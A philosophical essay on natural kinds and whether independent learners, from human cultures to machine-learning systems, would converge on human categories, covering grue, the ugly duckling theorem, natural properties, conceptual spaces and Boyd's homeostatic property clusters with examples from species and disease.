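# Natural Kinds, Property Clusters and Whether Independent Learners Would Share Human Categories

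## The claim that separate learners would find the same kinds

A natural kind is a grouping of things that reflects the structure of the world and not only the interests of those who classify. Chemical elements are the usual example, and biological species are an older but more controversial one. "Footwear under $100", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, is not a natural kind because it reflects only a shopper's budget. The idea goes back at least to Plato, who wrote in the *Phaedrus* that good divisions follow the joints of nature, as a competent butcher's cuts do. The term comes from nineteenth-century debates about which scientific classifications were valid. Philosophers still disagree about whether there are natural kinds and what would make a kind natural. Their disagreement bears on whether people, animals or machines that learned about the world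 separately would sort it in the same way.

Agreement between learners needs explaining because the same objects can be grouped in so many ways. Three objects can be grouped in five ways: all together, all apart, or with any one of them on its own. Ten objects can be grouped in 115,975 ways, according to Robert Dickau's *Bell Numbers*, a page on the mathematics of partitions, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one grouping over another. Yet most people who look at ten animals, four of them dogs, will see that the dogs belong together, even if one is a terrier and another is a husky. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how machines might form concepts, opens with the same puzzle. It uses the example of water, since peoples on different continents all seem to have formed the idea of a drinkable substance that flows, freezes and boils, without coordinating with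 each other.

A category is a grouping that a learner uses in thought, language or prediction. Natural kinds, if there are any, are in the world rather than in the learner. A learner is anything that forms categories from experience, such as a person, an animal, a scientific community or a trained neural network. Learners converge when they separately arrive at the same or nearly the same categories. Children learn how to use "dog" from adults, so agreement among neighbours about dogs is weak evidence that separate learners converge.

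Peoples with no history of contact provide better evidence. In *Revamping the Metaphysics of Ethnobiological Classification*, the philosopher David Ludwig recounts how the anthropologist Brent Berlin, while studying plant names among the Tzeltal Maya of southern Mexico, received a dissertation on the Hanunóo of the Philippines. The two peoples' plant categories were so alike that Berlin joked about ancient contact across the Pacific. The zoologist Ernst Mayr found that people in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for what he counted as 137 species of bird. He concluded that he and the local people were both dealing with "non-arbitrary discontinuities of nature".

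The match is sometimes less close. Ludwig's *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds* collects further figures. Jared Diamond found in 1966 that 85% of 110 bird categories used by the Fore, also of New Guinea, corresponded exactly to scientific ones. Berlin's team found that 61% of the Tzeltal's basic plant categories corresponded to scientific species. The Tzeltal also divide large fungi into fleshy ones that grow on the ground and ones that grow on trees or rotting wood, which mycologists would not recognise as a classification of species. Agreement seems to be high for birds and large animals and considerably lower for plants and fungi.

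### Three views of what makes a kind

Essentialists hold that every natural kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that all and only its members have and that explains what else they have in common. The essence of gold is atomic number 79, the number of protons in the nucleus. A metal that looked like gold but had a different atomic number would not be gold, and gold's atomic structure explains its colour and malleability. If all kinds were like this, we could easily expect separate learners to converge, because each kind would have one correct boundary that they could find if they looked hard enough. Biological species are a problem for this view, because biologists know of hardly any traits that belong to all members of a species and to nothing else, and mutation or drift could remove such a trait in later generations. Some essentialists, including Brian Ellis, respond by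 restricting natural kinds to physics and possibly chemistry. This protects the theory but excludes dogs and most of the other things for which people have everyday words.

Cluster theories have a weaker requirement, which is that a kind's properties tend to occur together for some causal reason. No single property is indispensable. Sunflowers usually have a large yellow flower head, a tall stem and broad, rough leaves because they share ancestors and interbreed, but a stunted sunflower without the tall stem is still a sunflower. The best-known version is Richard Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters, in which causal mechanisms keep the properties together. Clusters let a learner infer some properties from others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts "dog" in this respect with "round and green things", a class that includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and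 some tennis balls. A learner who knows only that something is round and green can infer very little else about it.

Conventionalists deny that nature privileges any classification. On this view, botanists and cooks sort plants to suit their own purposes, and neither group comes closer to natural divisions. Some conventionalists only doubt that science could ever find such divisions, while others deny that any exist. A conventionalist can admit that "dog" is a more useful category than "round and green things", but must then explain why, if not because dogs form a real group. Conventionalists can readily explain agreement between peoples by their shared needs, shared language and similar bodies. The same explanation implies that learners with quite different needs or bodies might well sort the world differently.

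Alexander Bird and Emma Tobin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), list six marks that philosophers have proposed for natural kinds:

- Members share natural properties.
- The kind supports induction, so that observed members are a guide to unobserved ones.
- The kind figures in laws of nature.
- Members really form a kind. This is meant to exclude groupings such as white things, whose members share one real property and not much more.
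- Kinds form a hierarchy, so that where two overlap, one contains the other.
- Boundaries are sharp. No atom lies between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18.

Cluster theorists don't require kinds in general to have sharp boundaries, though they accept that the elements have them. They can stay neutral about hierarchy, and they claim a place in laws for only some kinds. They keep induction, kindhood and shared properties, but they interpret shared properties more loosely. Members have many of the properties in the family, but there may be no property that all of them share.

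Given these concessions, a cluster theorist should expect separate learners to form nearly the same categories at best. Without sharp boundaries, two learners may agree about typical dogs but disagree about a wolf hybrid without either being wrong. Clusters can also cut across one another if there is no hierarchy, so one learner may settle on a cluster that another does not use.

### The argument for convergence

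Cluster theories nevertheless suggest a reason to expect independent learners to agree with humans. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. The world contains clusters of properties that causes hold together.
2. Learners that predict well must track those clusters.
3. Tracking the clusters gives different learners the same categories.
4. Human categories are among the categories that learners get in this way.

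Conclusion: independent learners that predict well would converge on human categories.

The first premise is the cluster theorist's basic claim, and a strong conventionalist will reject it at once. The usual argument for the second premise is a version of the no-miracles argument. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, inductions made with certain categories succeed so often that it would be a miracle if the categories did not match real divisions. An opponent can reply that people measure success by their own aims, so the argument cannot show that the divisions are independent of those aims. Another difficulty is Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented predicate "grue", which fits all past observations of emeralds as well as "green" does but leads to different predictions about future ones.

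The second premise also leaves open whether a good predictor must track all the clusters there are or only those that matter for what it predicts. A tide table, for example, predicts tides very well without any information about dogs. The conclusion follows only if the learners face a wide enough range of tasks that the clusters behind human categories affect their success.

Ludwig explains the third premise using Matthew Slater's account of stable property clusters. A cluster is stable if having some of its properties reliably, though not infallibly, indicates the rest. Slater compares it to a clique of five friends, where anyone who sees three of them at the mall can expect the other two to be nearby. Suppose that the Itza' Maya of Guatemala identify jaguars by a feature of their anatomy (P), a habit (Q) and an ecological role (R), while zoologists use P and Q together with genes (S) and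 ancestry (T). Ludwig imagines a third classifier who cares only about staying alive and attends to how likely an animal is to attack (U) and how best to behave on meeting it (V). This classifier shares no criteria with the zoologists, but both pick out the same animals because each set of properties makes the whole cluster probable, and vice versa.

Ludwig argues that people who classify animals by different criteria can still agree about jaguars. If categories were only conventions, agreement should fall as the criteria diverge, as it does among stamp collectors. A collector who sorts by country, date and value will partly agree with one who sorts by country, date and shape, because their criteria partly overlap. A collector who sorts by colour alone will agree with neither, except by luck.

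This is the best reason to take the third premise seriously, though the example makes the premise look stronger than it is. Pumas live in the same forests as jaguars, and someone who cared only about attacks might group the two cats together as dangerous animals. Causal clustering makes it possible for learners with different criteria to arrive at the same category. But clusters exist at many levels of detail, so whether the learners do arrive at the same one depends on how fine a distinction their criteria require.

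Even if separate learners reached the same categories, these might not be human ones, so the argument needs its fourth premise. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on features of language models that people may be unable to interpret, raises the possibility that two independently trained systems converge on an internal distinction for which humans have no adequate description. Such systems would satisfy the third premise without supporting the fourth. Humans also have categories, such as "weed" and "culinary vegetable", that depend at least as much on how people garden and cook as on causal clusters. The fourth premise is more plausible for "dog" than for these, and it probably has to be argued category by category.

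### Realism without convergence, and convergence without realism

Realism about kinds, the view that some groupings are natural, is easy to confuse with the prediction that learners will converge on the same groupings, but neither is a safe basis for inferring the other. Mayr inferred from agreement about birds that species are real. It is just as easy to make the reverse inference, that everyone will find species because they are real.

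The Itza' Maya class bats with birds, whereas zoologists, who classify by descent, class them with mammals. Ludwig points out that bats and birds typically share much besides flight: light bones, a keeled breastbone, a high metabolism, many of the same enemies, a diet of fruit or insects, and a role in spreading seeds through the forest. These similarities are real and have causes, among them the demands of flying. They also support predictions, particularly for people who want to know how their forest will grow. Many realists accept both groupings as natural. Their position is pluralism, the view that several cross-cutting classifications of the same things are equally legitimate. If pluralism is right, the first premise can be true while the third is false.

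By contrast, constellations show that separate cultures can agree on a group that is not a physical system. The Yolngu of northern Australia see the Southern Cross as a stingray, the Tainui of New Zealand see it as an anchor, and the Lokono of the Guianas see it as a curassow, a kind of bird. All of them group the same stars, but one of the four main stars is far nearer to Earth than the other three, and the stars do not form a physical system. *Perceptual grouping explains similarities in constellations across cultures* (Kemp, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020) compiled 605 star groupings from 27 cultures and counted 28% of them as recurring across cultures. The paper's program links stars using only their brightness and their closeness in the sky, adjusts for how crowded the surrounding region is, and keeps the strongest links. It captured 98% of the recurring groupings and 80% of the whole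 collection.

A grouping counted as "captured" if it matched the program's output at a low threshold of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Kemp and colleagues used whichever setting of the program fitted each grouping best. The 98% therefore does not mean that the program produced near-perfect copies. But the program had no information about what the stars are made of or how they formed, and it still reproduced much of what distant cultures' groupings have in common. Shared eyesight seems to be enough to produce a good deal of convergence, even on groupings that are not natural kinds.

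Critics raised the same objection to Mayr's inference in the 1980s. Many cultures have the category "tree", as Ludwig notes, but it matches no group in scientific taxonomy, and the anthropologist Scott Atran traced categories of this sort to the way human minds process what they see. Agreement about jaguars could in principle have the same source. But the jaguar category remains useful for prediction, which counts against this explanation. Someone who learns that an animal is a jaguar can predict its diet, anatomy and offspring. Learning that a star belongs to the Southern Cross, by comparison, helps an observer find it but reveals little about its age or composition.

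Similar internal structures in different machine-learning models do not by themselves show that the models have found a shared reality, according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). The models may instead have arrived at the same statistical summary of their data, and some of the apparent similarity may come from chance correlations. Two networks trained on the same photographs are also both influenced by what the photographers chose to photograph.

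## Grue and the choice of predicates

The argument for convergence relies on the claim that learners who predict well must track causal clusters. But a learner's record of good predictions covers only cases it has already met. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the same record can fit two generalisations that imply different predictions about future cases. His example uses an invented predicate, "grue". A predicate is a word or phrase, such as "green" or "made of gold", that is true of some things and false of others.

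### The emerald example

A thing is grue if and only if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future time *t*, or it is blue and no one examines it before *t*.

Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds so far and found them all green. Since *t* is still in the future, each of the thousand is also grue. The observations that support "all emeralds are green" therefore support "all emeralds are grue" in the same way. Yet the first hypothesis implies that any emerald not examined before *t* is green, while the second implies that it is blue.

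A thing does not have to change colour at *t* to be grue, though readers often suppose that it does, a misunderstanding that Goodman later corrected. A green emerald examined last year stays both green and grue. If the grue hypothesis were true, emeralds first examined after *t* would have been blue all along, even before anyone dug them up.

Probability theory does not break the tie. Both hypotheses imply that the thousand stones would turn out green, so each gives the evidence *E* a probability of 1. By Bayes's theorem it follows that

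P(all green | *E*) / P(all grue | *E*) = P(all green) / P(all grue).

The observations do not change the ratio between the probabilities of the green and grue hypotheses. Anyone who is now confident that the next emerald will be green, whenever it turns up, must therefore have thought the green hypothesis far more probable to begin with.

Goodman called this the new riddle of induction. The old riddle, from David Hume, was why the past should be any guide to the future. Goodman asked which patterns in past experience we should expect to continue, since they cannot all do so. A predicate is projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. Nearly everyone agrees that "green" is projectible and "grue" is not, but it is hard to say why.

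The puzzle affects kinds as well as colours. Goodman also invented "emerose", which applies to emeralds examined before *t* and to roses examined later. Every emerose observed so far has been green, so by the same reasoning we should expect those later roses to be green. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) warn in *Conceptual spaces* that if we may project contrived predicates like these, anything can seem to confirm anything else.

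### Grue and bleen

The obvious complaint is that the definition of "grue" mentions a time and "green" has no such definition. Goodman's answer was a companion predicate, "bleen". A thing is bleen if and only if either someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or no one examines it before *t* and it is green. The four possible cases are these:

| | Someone examines it before *t* | No one examines it before *t* |
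|---|---|---|
| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their ordinary colour words could use the same table to define ours. A thing is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if no one does and it is bleen. A thing is blue if someone examines it before *t* and it is bleen, or if no one does and it is grue. To these speakers, "green" is the contrived word, because its definition mentions a date. Anyone who objects to "grue" for the same reason is assuming that green and blue are the right place to start, which is the point at issue.

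The philosopher of science John Norton objects that the symmetry holds only in highly contrived cases. In the real world, an emerald's colour is connected to many other facts. For example, it depends on traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal, which absorb some wavelengths of light and let others through. A speaker who adopted "grue" but left chemistry and optics alone would have to say that chromium works differently in stones first examined after the cutoff date. To restore the symmetry, someone would have to rewrite all of science in grue-like terms. Norton argues that the two complete sciences would then describe the same physical facts, or differ in a way that no one could express, and that no account of induction should have to choose between them.

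I find Norton's objection persuasive as an explanation of why no working scientist worries about grue. It is less helpful for a learner who does not yet know any chemistry, because the generalisation that chromium makes emeralds green also comes from past cases and has its own grue-like rival. Whether thoroughly relabelling the observations makes any real difference also matters for the mathematical proofs that separate learners must recover the same categories.

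### Two learners with the same data

Suppose two learners see the same thousand emeralds but use different features, meaning the properties by which a learner describes things before grouping them. One learner records each stone as green or blue, and the other records it as grue or bleen. Both follow the rule of expecting the next emerald to have whatever feature all the earlier ones had. Both are always right until *t*. When a miner digs up a new stone after *t*, the green-blue learner expects it to be green, while the grue-bleen learner expects it to be grue, which means blue for a stone not examined before *t*. No test on stones examined before *t* could have revealed this difference, and neither learner has misapplied the rule.

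Any property that separates what a learner has seen from what it has not, such as a date or a place, can be used to build a grue-like predicate. If all thousand stones came from Colombia, a learner could describe them with a predicate that is true of green things from Colombia and blue things from anywhere else. The learner would predict the stones' colors correctly until it met an emerald from Zambia, which it would expect to be blue.

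Two learners can therefore both predict well so far and still disagree. To agree, they also need to start with similar features or have further experience that exposes the bad ones. One possible reply is that learners could ignore particular features and group things by overall similarity.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on information theory and pattern recognition, proved in the 1960s that this will not work if every possible predicate counts equally. Take three birds: a white swan that is asleep, a white swan that is awake, and a grey duckling that is awake. There are only eight ways for a predicate to apply or fail to apply to three things, so eight predicates cover every case:

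| Predicate | Sleeping swan | Waking swan | Duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | yes | yes | no |
| awake | no | yes | yes |
| white if and only if asleep | yes | no | yes |
| white or grey | yes | yes | yes |
| asleep | yes | no | no |
| white and awake | no | yes | no |
| grey | no | no | yes |
| white and grey | no | no | no |

The two swans share two predicates, "white" and "white or grey". The sleeping swan and the duckling also share two, "white if and only if asleep" and "white or grey". The waking swan and the duckling share two as well. By this count, the duckling is as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other. Watanabe named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

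However many animals are compared, every pair belongs together in the same number of classes. The philosopher Ben Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, quotes Goodman's general formula: any two of *n* things belong together in exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty classes. With ten animals, two dogs share 256 of the 1,023 classes, and so do a dog and a goose.

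Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats grue and the ugly duckling as two examples of the same dependence on language. The swan predicate in the table, "white if and only if asleep", looks artificial, as "grue" does, and the two have the same form. Among things that are either green or blue, the grue ones are those that are green if and only if someone examines them before *t*. We can't dismiss the swan predicate for being complicated, because speakers who had a single word for it could define "asleep" as "white if and only if" that word applies.

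Blumson considers several ways to avoid the conclusion. One is to attribute it to the infinite number of possible predicates, but the example with three birds involves no infinities. Another is to deny that every predicate stands for a real property, but Blumson argues that many theories of this sort still fail. David Armstrong's theory, for instance, admits combined properties, such as being golden and round, but no negative or either-or properties. Blumson argues that it leaves each thing with at most one property, so that different things do not resemble one another at all. Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties but give more weight to those that are more natural or important.

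This means that the data alone do not determine which things resemble each other. Any learner that finds two dogs more alike than a dog and a goose is giving some predicates more weight than others, and learners with different weights may sort the same animals differently. Philosophers who have tried to solve Goodman's riddle disagree mainly about where the weights come from.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's answer appealed to the history of our language. People have used "green" in a great many predictions, and no one has seriously used "grue" in any, so "green" is, in Goodman's term, much better entrenched. He held that when two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should reject the one whose predicate is much less entrenched. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a word picks out, not to the word itself, so the French word "vert" is as entrenched as "green". New scientific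 terms can inherit some entrenchment from related older ones.

The main objection to entrenchment is that it describes a habit without justifying it. A community that had always projected "grue" could appeal to its own history just as legitimately. Scholz and Vosgerau make the objection more precise by separating two problems that a theory of good predicates might solve. The problem of abundance is to pick out a small set from the huge number of possible predicates. The problem of objectivity is to make sure that the chosen predicates correspond to real properties. Entrenchment solves only the problem of abundance, and Goodman did not think the problem of objectivity could be solved.

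Entrenchment gives learners a reason to agree only if they share a history of using the same predicates, as neighbours do. It therefore makes the match between the plant categories of the Tzeltal and the Hanunóo, who share no such history, look like a coincidence. Richard Boyd's view makes agreement between strangers easier to explain, because he holds that inquirers learn from experience which predicates are projectible.

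### An innate sense of similarity

W. V. Quine, Goodman's colleague at Harvard, looked to biology for the weights. A child who hears "red" applied to a few objects can extend the word to new ones only if some things already strike the child as more alike than others. In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine calls this sense of similarity one of our "animal endowments" and suggests that natural selection produced it. Animals whose groupings led to bad predictions, for instance about which berries were poisonous, would have tended to leave fewer offspring.

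Natural selection, however, has so far acted only before *t*, so ancestors who projected "grue" would have survived just as well as ancestors who projected "green". A defender of the evolutionary explanation can answer that grue-detecting senses would have to track which objects someone had already examined, which would take extra resources and bring no benefit. That seems right about animals, but the explanation then depends on which mechanisms take fewer resources to build as well as on which predictions came true.

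Scholz and Vosgerau raise a different difficulty, that a useful way of thinking need not be accurate. Human colour categories have served us well, but they do not match the physical spectrum of light. Quine largely accepted this. He thought that people revise their innate sense of similarity as they mature, sometimes developing several systems of kinds, and that science eventually replaces it with standards taken from theory.

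Quine's account explains agreement among humans much better than entrenchment does, because it covers peoples who never met. It also suggests that other animals should agree with us where their ancestors faced similar problems with similar senses. A learner with no such ancestry has no inherited sense of similarity, so if it groups things as people do, the explanation must lie in its data, its design or the world. The later, scientific stage of Quine's account might lead such a learner to agree with human scientists, but only if the world itself leads different theories towards the same standards.

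### Natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis argues that the greater weight of some properties has a basis in the world. He counts any class of possible things as a property, however miscellaneous the class, so properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". Any two things share infinitely many of them. Lewis thinks only a small minority are natural. Things that share natural properties really resemble each other, and these properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause.

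Naturalness comes in degrees. According to Lewis, being metallic is not perfectly natural, but it comes close because a tight family of natural properties lies behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* illustrates differences in naturalness with pairs such as being electrically charged versus being electrically charged and not part of a fish. Being green and being grue form another pair. Green is probably not perfectly natural either, but it only has to be more natural than grue.

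Lewis also uses naturalness to settle what words and thoughts are about. If two interpretations of someone's word are otherwise equally good, the better one assigns the more natural property. An interpreter who followed this rule would be slow to conclude that a stranger had the concept of grue. But the rule concerns how we interpret learners, so it would not stop a learner disposed to expect blue emeralds from expecting them.

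It is hard to see how a learner could find out which properties are natural. Lewis says that scientists discover natural properties and laws of nature together, as a package. But before *t*, observations of emeralds fit a package built on grue as well as one built on green. Some philosophers also doubt that natural properties are needed at all. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes ways to modify Lewis's accounts so that none requires perfectly natural properties. Others, whom Scholz and Vosgerau discuss, would let each science begin with its own basic predicates and look for the best system of laws stated in them. The world would still determine how good each system is, but two learners with different vocabularies could both end up with good systems.

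If Lewis is right, the same properties are natural for all learners, whatever their history or biology. Neither Goodman nor Quine offers such a common standard. Learners may still not agree, because a learner might never find the natural properties or might do well enough without them.

### Convex regions

The Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors measured similarity by distance rather than by counting shared properties. In his theory, a mind represents things as points in a conceptual space, and things that seem similar lie close together. The space for colour has three dimensions: saturation, brightness and hue, which runs in a circle. Researchers can reconstruct it from people's judgements of how similar pairs of colours look.

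On this theory, a natural property corresponds to a convex region of the space. A region is convex if every point between any two of its points is also in it. The region for green is convex. To test grue, we need to add a dimension for the date on which someone first examines a thing. Take two grue stones, a green one first examined a century before *t* and a blue one first examined the day after *t*. The points between them include bluish stones first examined a week before *t*, which are bleen, so the region for grue is not convex.

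Gärdenfors's convexity criterion is exact and, unlike entrenchment, does not depend on what anyone has said before. But which properties count as natural depends on the choice of space. If one dimension ran from grue to bleen instead of from green to blue, grue would be convex and green would not. Gärdenfors worried that people could pick a space to make their favourite properties natural, but he answered that we do not choose our spaces, because they adapt to reality as we interact with it. Scholz and Vosgerau reply that this repeats Quine's appeal to evolution and has the same weakness, since successful interaction guarantees usefulness but not truth.

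Scholz and Vosgerau add that the criterion lets in too much. Orcs and wizards are not part of the structure of the world, yet people probably represent them with convex concepts, just as they do tigers. Gärdenfors could answer that he meant convexity only as a necessary condition. But he and the philosopher Igor Douven have since added principles of economy, such as a good balance between informativeness and simplicity, as a step towards a sufficient condition, and Scholz and Vosgerau expect fictional kinds to satisfy those too. They conclude that the theory solves the problem of abundance but not the problem of objectivity, and that its proponents should speak of "cognitive sparseness" rather than naturalness.

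Their own remedy adds an account of how concepts arise from action. A learner finds stable correlations between what it does and what it then perceives. Some depend mostly on convention, such as eating spaghetti with a fork and spoon, while others depend mostly on the world. For example, no one can carry a rod crosswise through a gap narrower than the rod is long, and any learner that moves rods about could discover this, whatever its language. The proposal is promising for sizes and shapes, but it does not remove Goodman's puzzle, because every correlation a learner has found so far was also found before *t*.

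Convexity would make learners agree if they had the same space and divided it in the same way. But Douven concedes that a space might have more than one optimal division, since rotating a good division can produce another, though he argues that the good divisions are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The theory plausibly explains why colour words have similar meanings across human languages, since humans have similar eyes. It makes no prediction about a learner with different senses until someone specifies that learner's space.

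### Short descriptions

Another common reply is to prefer the hypothesis with the shorter description. "All emeralds are green" is shorter than the grue hypothesis, which in the same vocabulary becomes something like "all emeralds examined before *t* are green and all others are blue". If shorter hypotheses are more probable at the outset, the green hypothesis starts out more probable and remains so after the thousand stones are examined.

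In the language of grue and bleen, "All emeralds are grue" is the shorter sentence, and the green hypothesis needs a clause about *t*. Lewis points out that for any theory, however complicated, we can invent a predicate *F* that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. We can then state the whole theory in one line, as "everything is *F*". Lewis concludes that we can compare theories for simplicity only if we restrict their basic vocabulary, and he proposes to restrict it to words for perfectly natural properties. Brevity then depends on naturalness, so we cannot use it as a substitute.

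The invariance theorem, a result in computer science, provides a partial defence by limiting how much the choice of language can affect the length of a description. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a fixed number *c* such that the shortest description of anything in one is at most *c* bits longer than in the other, because a programmer can always put a translator at the front. The theorem does not settle the case of the emeralds, because the green and grue hypotheses differ in length by only a modest number of bits, and *c* may be larger.

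A fixed disadvantage can cause only a limited number of mistakes, however. Suppose an ideal learner gives every hypothesis it can describe a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is the hypothesis's length in bits, using a code in which the weights add up to no more than 1. It predicts whether each new emerald will be green or blue by a weighted vote, and it discards hypotheses that prove wrong. Each mistaken prediction therefore removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the hypotheses that won the vote held at least that much. The true hypothesis always keeps its weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so the learner can make at most *L* mistakes. If all emeralds are green, and saying so takes 40 bits in the language of grue and bleen, the learner will make at most 40 mistakes, however many emeralds it sees.

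Two such learners with different languages would therefore make the same predictions in nearly all cases, if each language could express the truth. For learners with no common history or biology, this is a stronger reason to expect agreement than entrenchment or natural selection. But the limit is on the number of mistakes, not their timing, so a learner could predict perfectly for centuries and then be wrong about the first stone examined after *t*. The learners also would not need to share any categories. After correcting itself, the grue-bleen learner could hold that emeralds are grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, and so be right about every emerald without using the category "green".

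## Homeostatic property clusters

Goodman explained the difference between "green" and "grue" by the history of language, and Quine explained it by biology. Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science at Cornell University, appealed to causes instead. On his theory, a category supports predictions when something in the world causes its members' properties to occur together, and inquirers have to learn from experience which categories meet this condition. Learners with no common language or ancestry might then still agree on categories, because they could all discover the same causes.

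### The two parts of the definition

In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) loosens an older definition of natural kinds. As he describes it, philosophers in that tradition defined a natural kind by a set of properties that all and only the kind's members have. Such a definition was useful because many other properties came with the defining ones, as gold's colour comes with its atomic number. Boyd suggests letting the whole family of correlated properties define the kind, and allowing that the correlations may be imperfect.

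The definition includes both the cluster and its mechanisms, the causal processes that make the properties occur together. In physiology, "homeostasis" refers to the way a body keeps conditions such as its temperature fairly steady, and Boyd applies the word to whatever keeps a cluster of properties fairly stable. In some kinds, an underlying process maintains the whole cluster, while in others the properties support one another directly, so that having some of them makes a thing more likely to have the rest. De Canson (2026) points out in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that later writers usually recognise only underlying processes, although Boyd allowed for both.

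Boyd thinks that inquirers have to discover, through scientific theory, which properties belong to the cluster, which mechanisms matter, and how much weight each should have. Everyone who uses a word may therefore be wrong about its definition. People could talk about jaguars for centuries while agreeing on a false account of what makes an animal a jaguar. Boyd thinks their word would still refer to jaguars, because reference depends on causal connections between the animals and people's use of the word, not on anyone's having the right definition.

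Wilson, Barker and Brigandt (2007), in *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, use a schematic example to show how much variation the theory permits. Suppose a kind's cluster consists of ten properties, *a* to *j*. One individual has *a*, *c*, *e* and *g*, and another has *b*, *d*, *f* and *h*. Both may belong to the kind even though they share none of the ten properties. A third individual, with *g*, *h*, *i* and *j*, may not belong even though it shares one property with each of the others.

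Counting properties cannot settle these cases. A rule that members need at least four of the ten would let in all three individuals, and it would also be a necessary and sufficient condition, which Boyd wanted to avoid. Wilson and colleagues answer that membership depends on the mechanisms. When an individual lacks some properties, biologists have to find out which causal connections are missing as a result and how much of the cluster's power to explain and predict remains. They doubt that any general formula could replace this work. That seems reasonable for biology, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a list of traits isn't enough to tell whether two learners have found the same kind.

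### How a species holds together

Biological species are Boyd's main example. Jaguars typically have spotted coats, heavy jaws and solitary habits, so someone who knows that an animal is a jaguar can expect it to have all of these traits. Several mechanisms cause these traits to occur together.

Wilson and colleagues describe two ways in which interbreeding keeps the members of a species genetically similar. It spreads common genes, and unusual or invading genes that work badly with the common ones tend to be at a disadvantage. It also carries useful new genes from one part of the species to the rest. Interbreeding in turn depends on shared genes, because genes influence how animals choose mates and whether their offspring are healthy and fertile. Shared genes and the ability to interbreed are therefore an example of properties that directly support each other.

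Development and natural selection also help keep a species' properties clustered. Members of a species inherit similar ways of growing, which limit the variations that can appear. They usually live in similar conditions, so selection favors similar traits. A jaguar born with weak jaws would probably catch less prey and leave fewer offspring. Members have so much in common to begin with because they descend from the same founding population. The importance of each mechanism varies by species. Asexual organisms do not interbreed, so descent, development and selection alone must account for the properties they share.

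No single trait is necessary for membership in a species. Some jaguars have black coats, some are sterile, and one that has lost its teeth is still a jaguar. Wilson and colleagues argue that this variation is part of what a species is. One electron can in effect stand for all the others because differences between electrons do not matter in physics, but one tiger cannot stand for all tigers because natural selection acts on differences between animals. A biologist who treated every difference as a departure from the true tiger would be ignoring the variation that evolution requires.

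They also distinguish the more basic properties in a cluster from the surface properties that depend on them. Many of the basic ones are relations, such as being descended from a certain population or being able to mate with other members, which an observer cannot see in a single animal. But coat, shape and behaviour tend to go together because of these basic properties, and naturalists recognised many species reliably from such features long before they understood inheritance. A learner can therefore find a category without knowing the mechanisms that sustain it. This helps to explain how hunters and zoologists could agree about jaguars, and it suggests that a learner with access only to appearances could sometimes agree with them.

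### Why the boundary is vague

New species usually develop from old ones through intermediate populations. Suppose a river changes course and divides a population of jaguars, and after thousands of generations the animals on one side no longer breed successfully with those on the other. At some point the two populations were neither clearly one species nor clearly two, because some of the mechanisms that keep a species' properties clustered had weakened while others still operated. In such cases, according to Boyd, biological theory and method may not determine whether an animal belongs to the original species.

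A biologist could remove the vagueness, for example by choosing an exact level of genetic difference at which a new species begins. Boyd argues that this would make the classification worse, because the line would separate almost identical populations and hide how inherited variation gradually turned one species into another. Evolution depends on such variation, so a category that hid it would mislead its users. He therefore regards vague boundaries as a consequence of fitting categories to the world, at least where the world contains intermediate cases.

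Sometimes an animal does belong to a species but biologists lack the evidence to show it, and Wilson and colleagues say the remedy is more research. But where the boundary itself is vague, learners may draw it in different places, as they may with a wolf hybrid. A test that required identical boundaries would count these disagreements against the theory, even though the theory predicts them.

### Multiple sclerosis

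Diseases provide a second example. De Canson argues that anyone who thinks diseases are natural kinds should regard them as homeostatic property clusters, but does not try to prove that they are natural kinds. Multiple sclerosis shows how a disease could be such a cluster. Immune cells called T cells attack myelin, the insulating layer around nerve fibres, and attract other immune cells that do further damage. The destruction of myelin leaves scarred patches, or plaques, and disrupts the signals that the fibres carry.

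This process explains four kinds of fact about the disease:

- Patients may lose vision when plaques form on the optic nerve, and damage elsewhere can cause bladder problems.
- Brain and spinal scans show lesions where the plaques are.
- Many patients improve on drugs that suppress the immune system.
- Disability tends to increase because the loss of myelin gets worse over time, though not at the same rate in everyone.

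A doctor who recognises the disease from a patient's eyesight and scans can therefore make a reasonable guess about treatment and prognosis. Fatigue is the most debilitating symptom for many patients, but de Canson notes that researchers do not yet understand how the process causes it. The theory allows for this, since a mechanism can hold a cluster together before anyone has worked out how. Medical researchers routinely rely on this possibility when they notice that certain symptoms tend to occur together and look for a process that would explain why.

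"Fever of unknown origin", by contrast, groups patients who share a symptom and possibly nothing else, so de Canson does not count it as a kind. Many people have slightly low iron and no symptoms, and on de Canson's account they do not have a disease, because their deficiency does not start a process that produces a cluster of further properties. In iron-deficiency anaemia, the same deficiency does start such a process. It reduces the production of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, and the resulting lack of oxygen causes dizziness and fatigue. A transfusion can help because it supplies healthy red cells.

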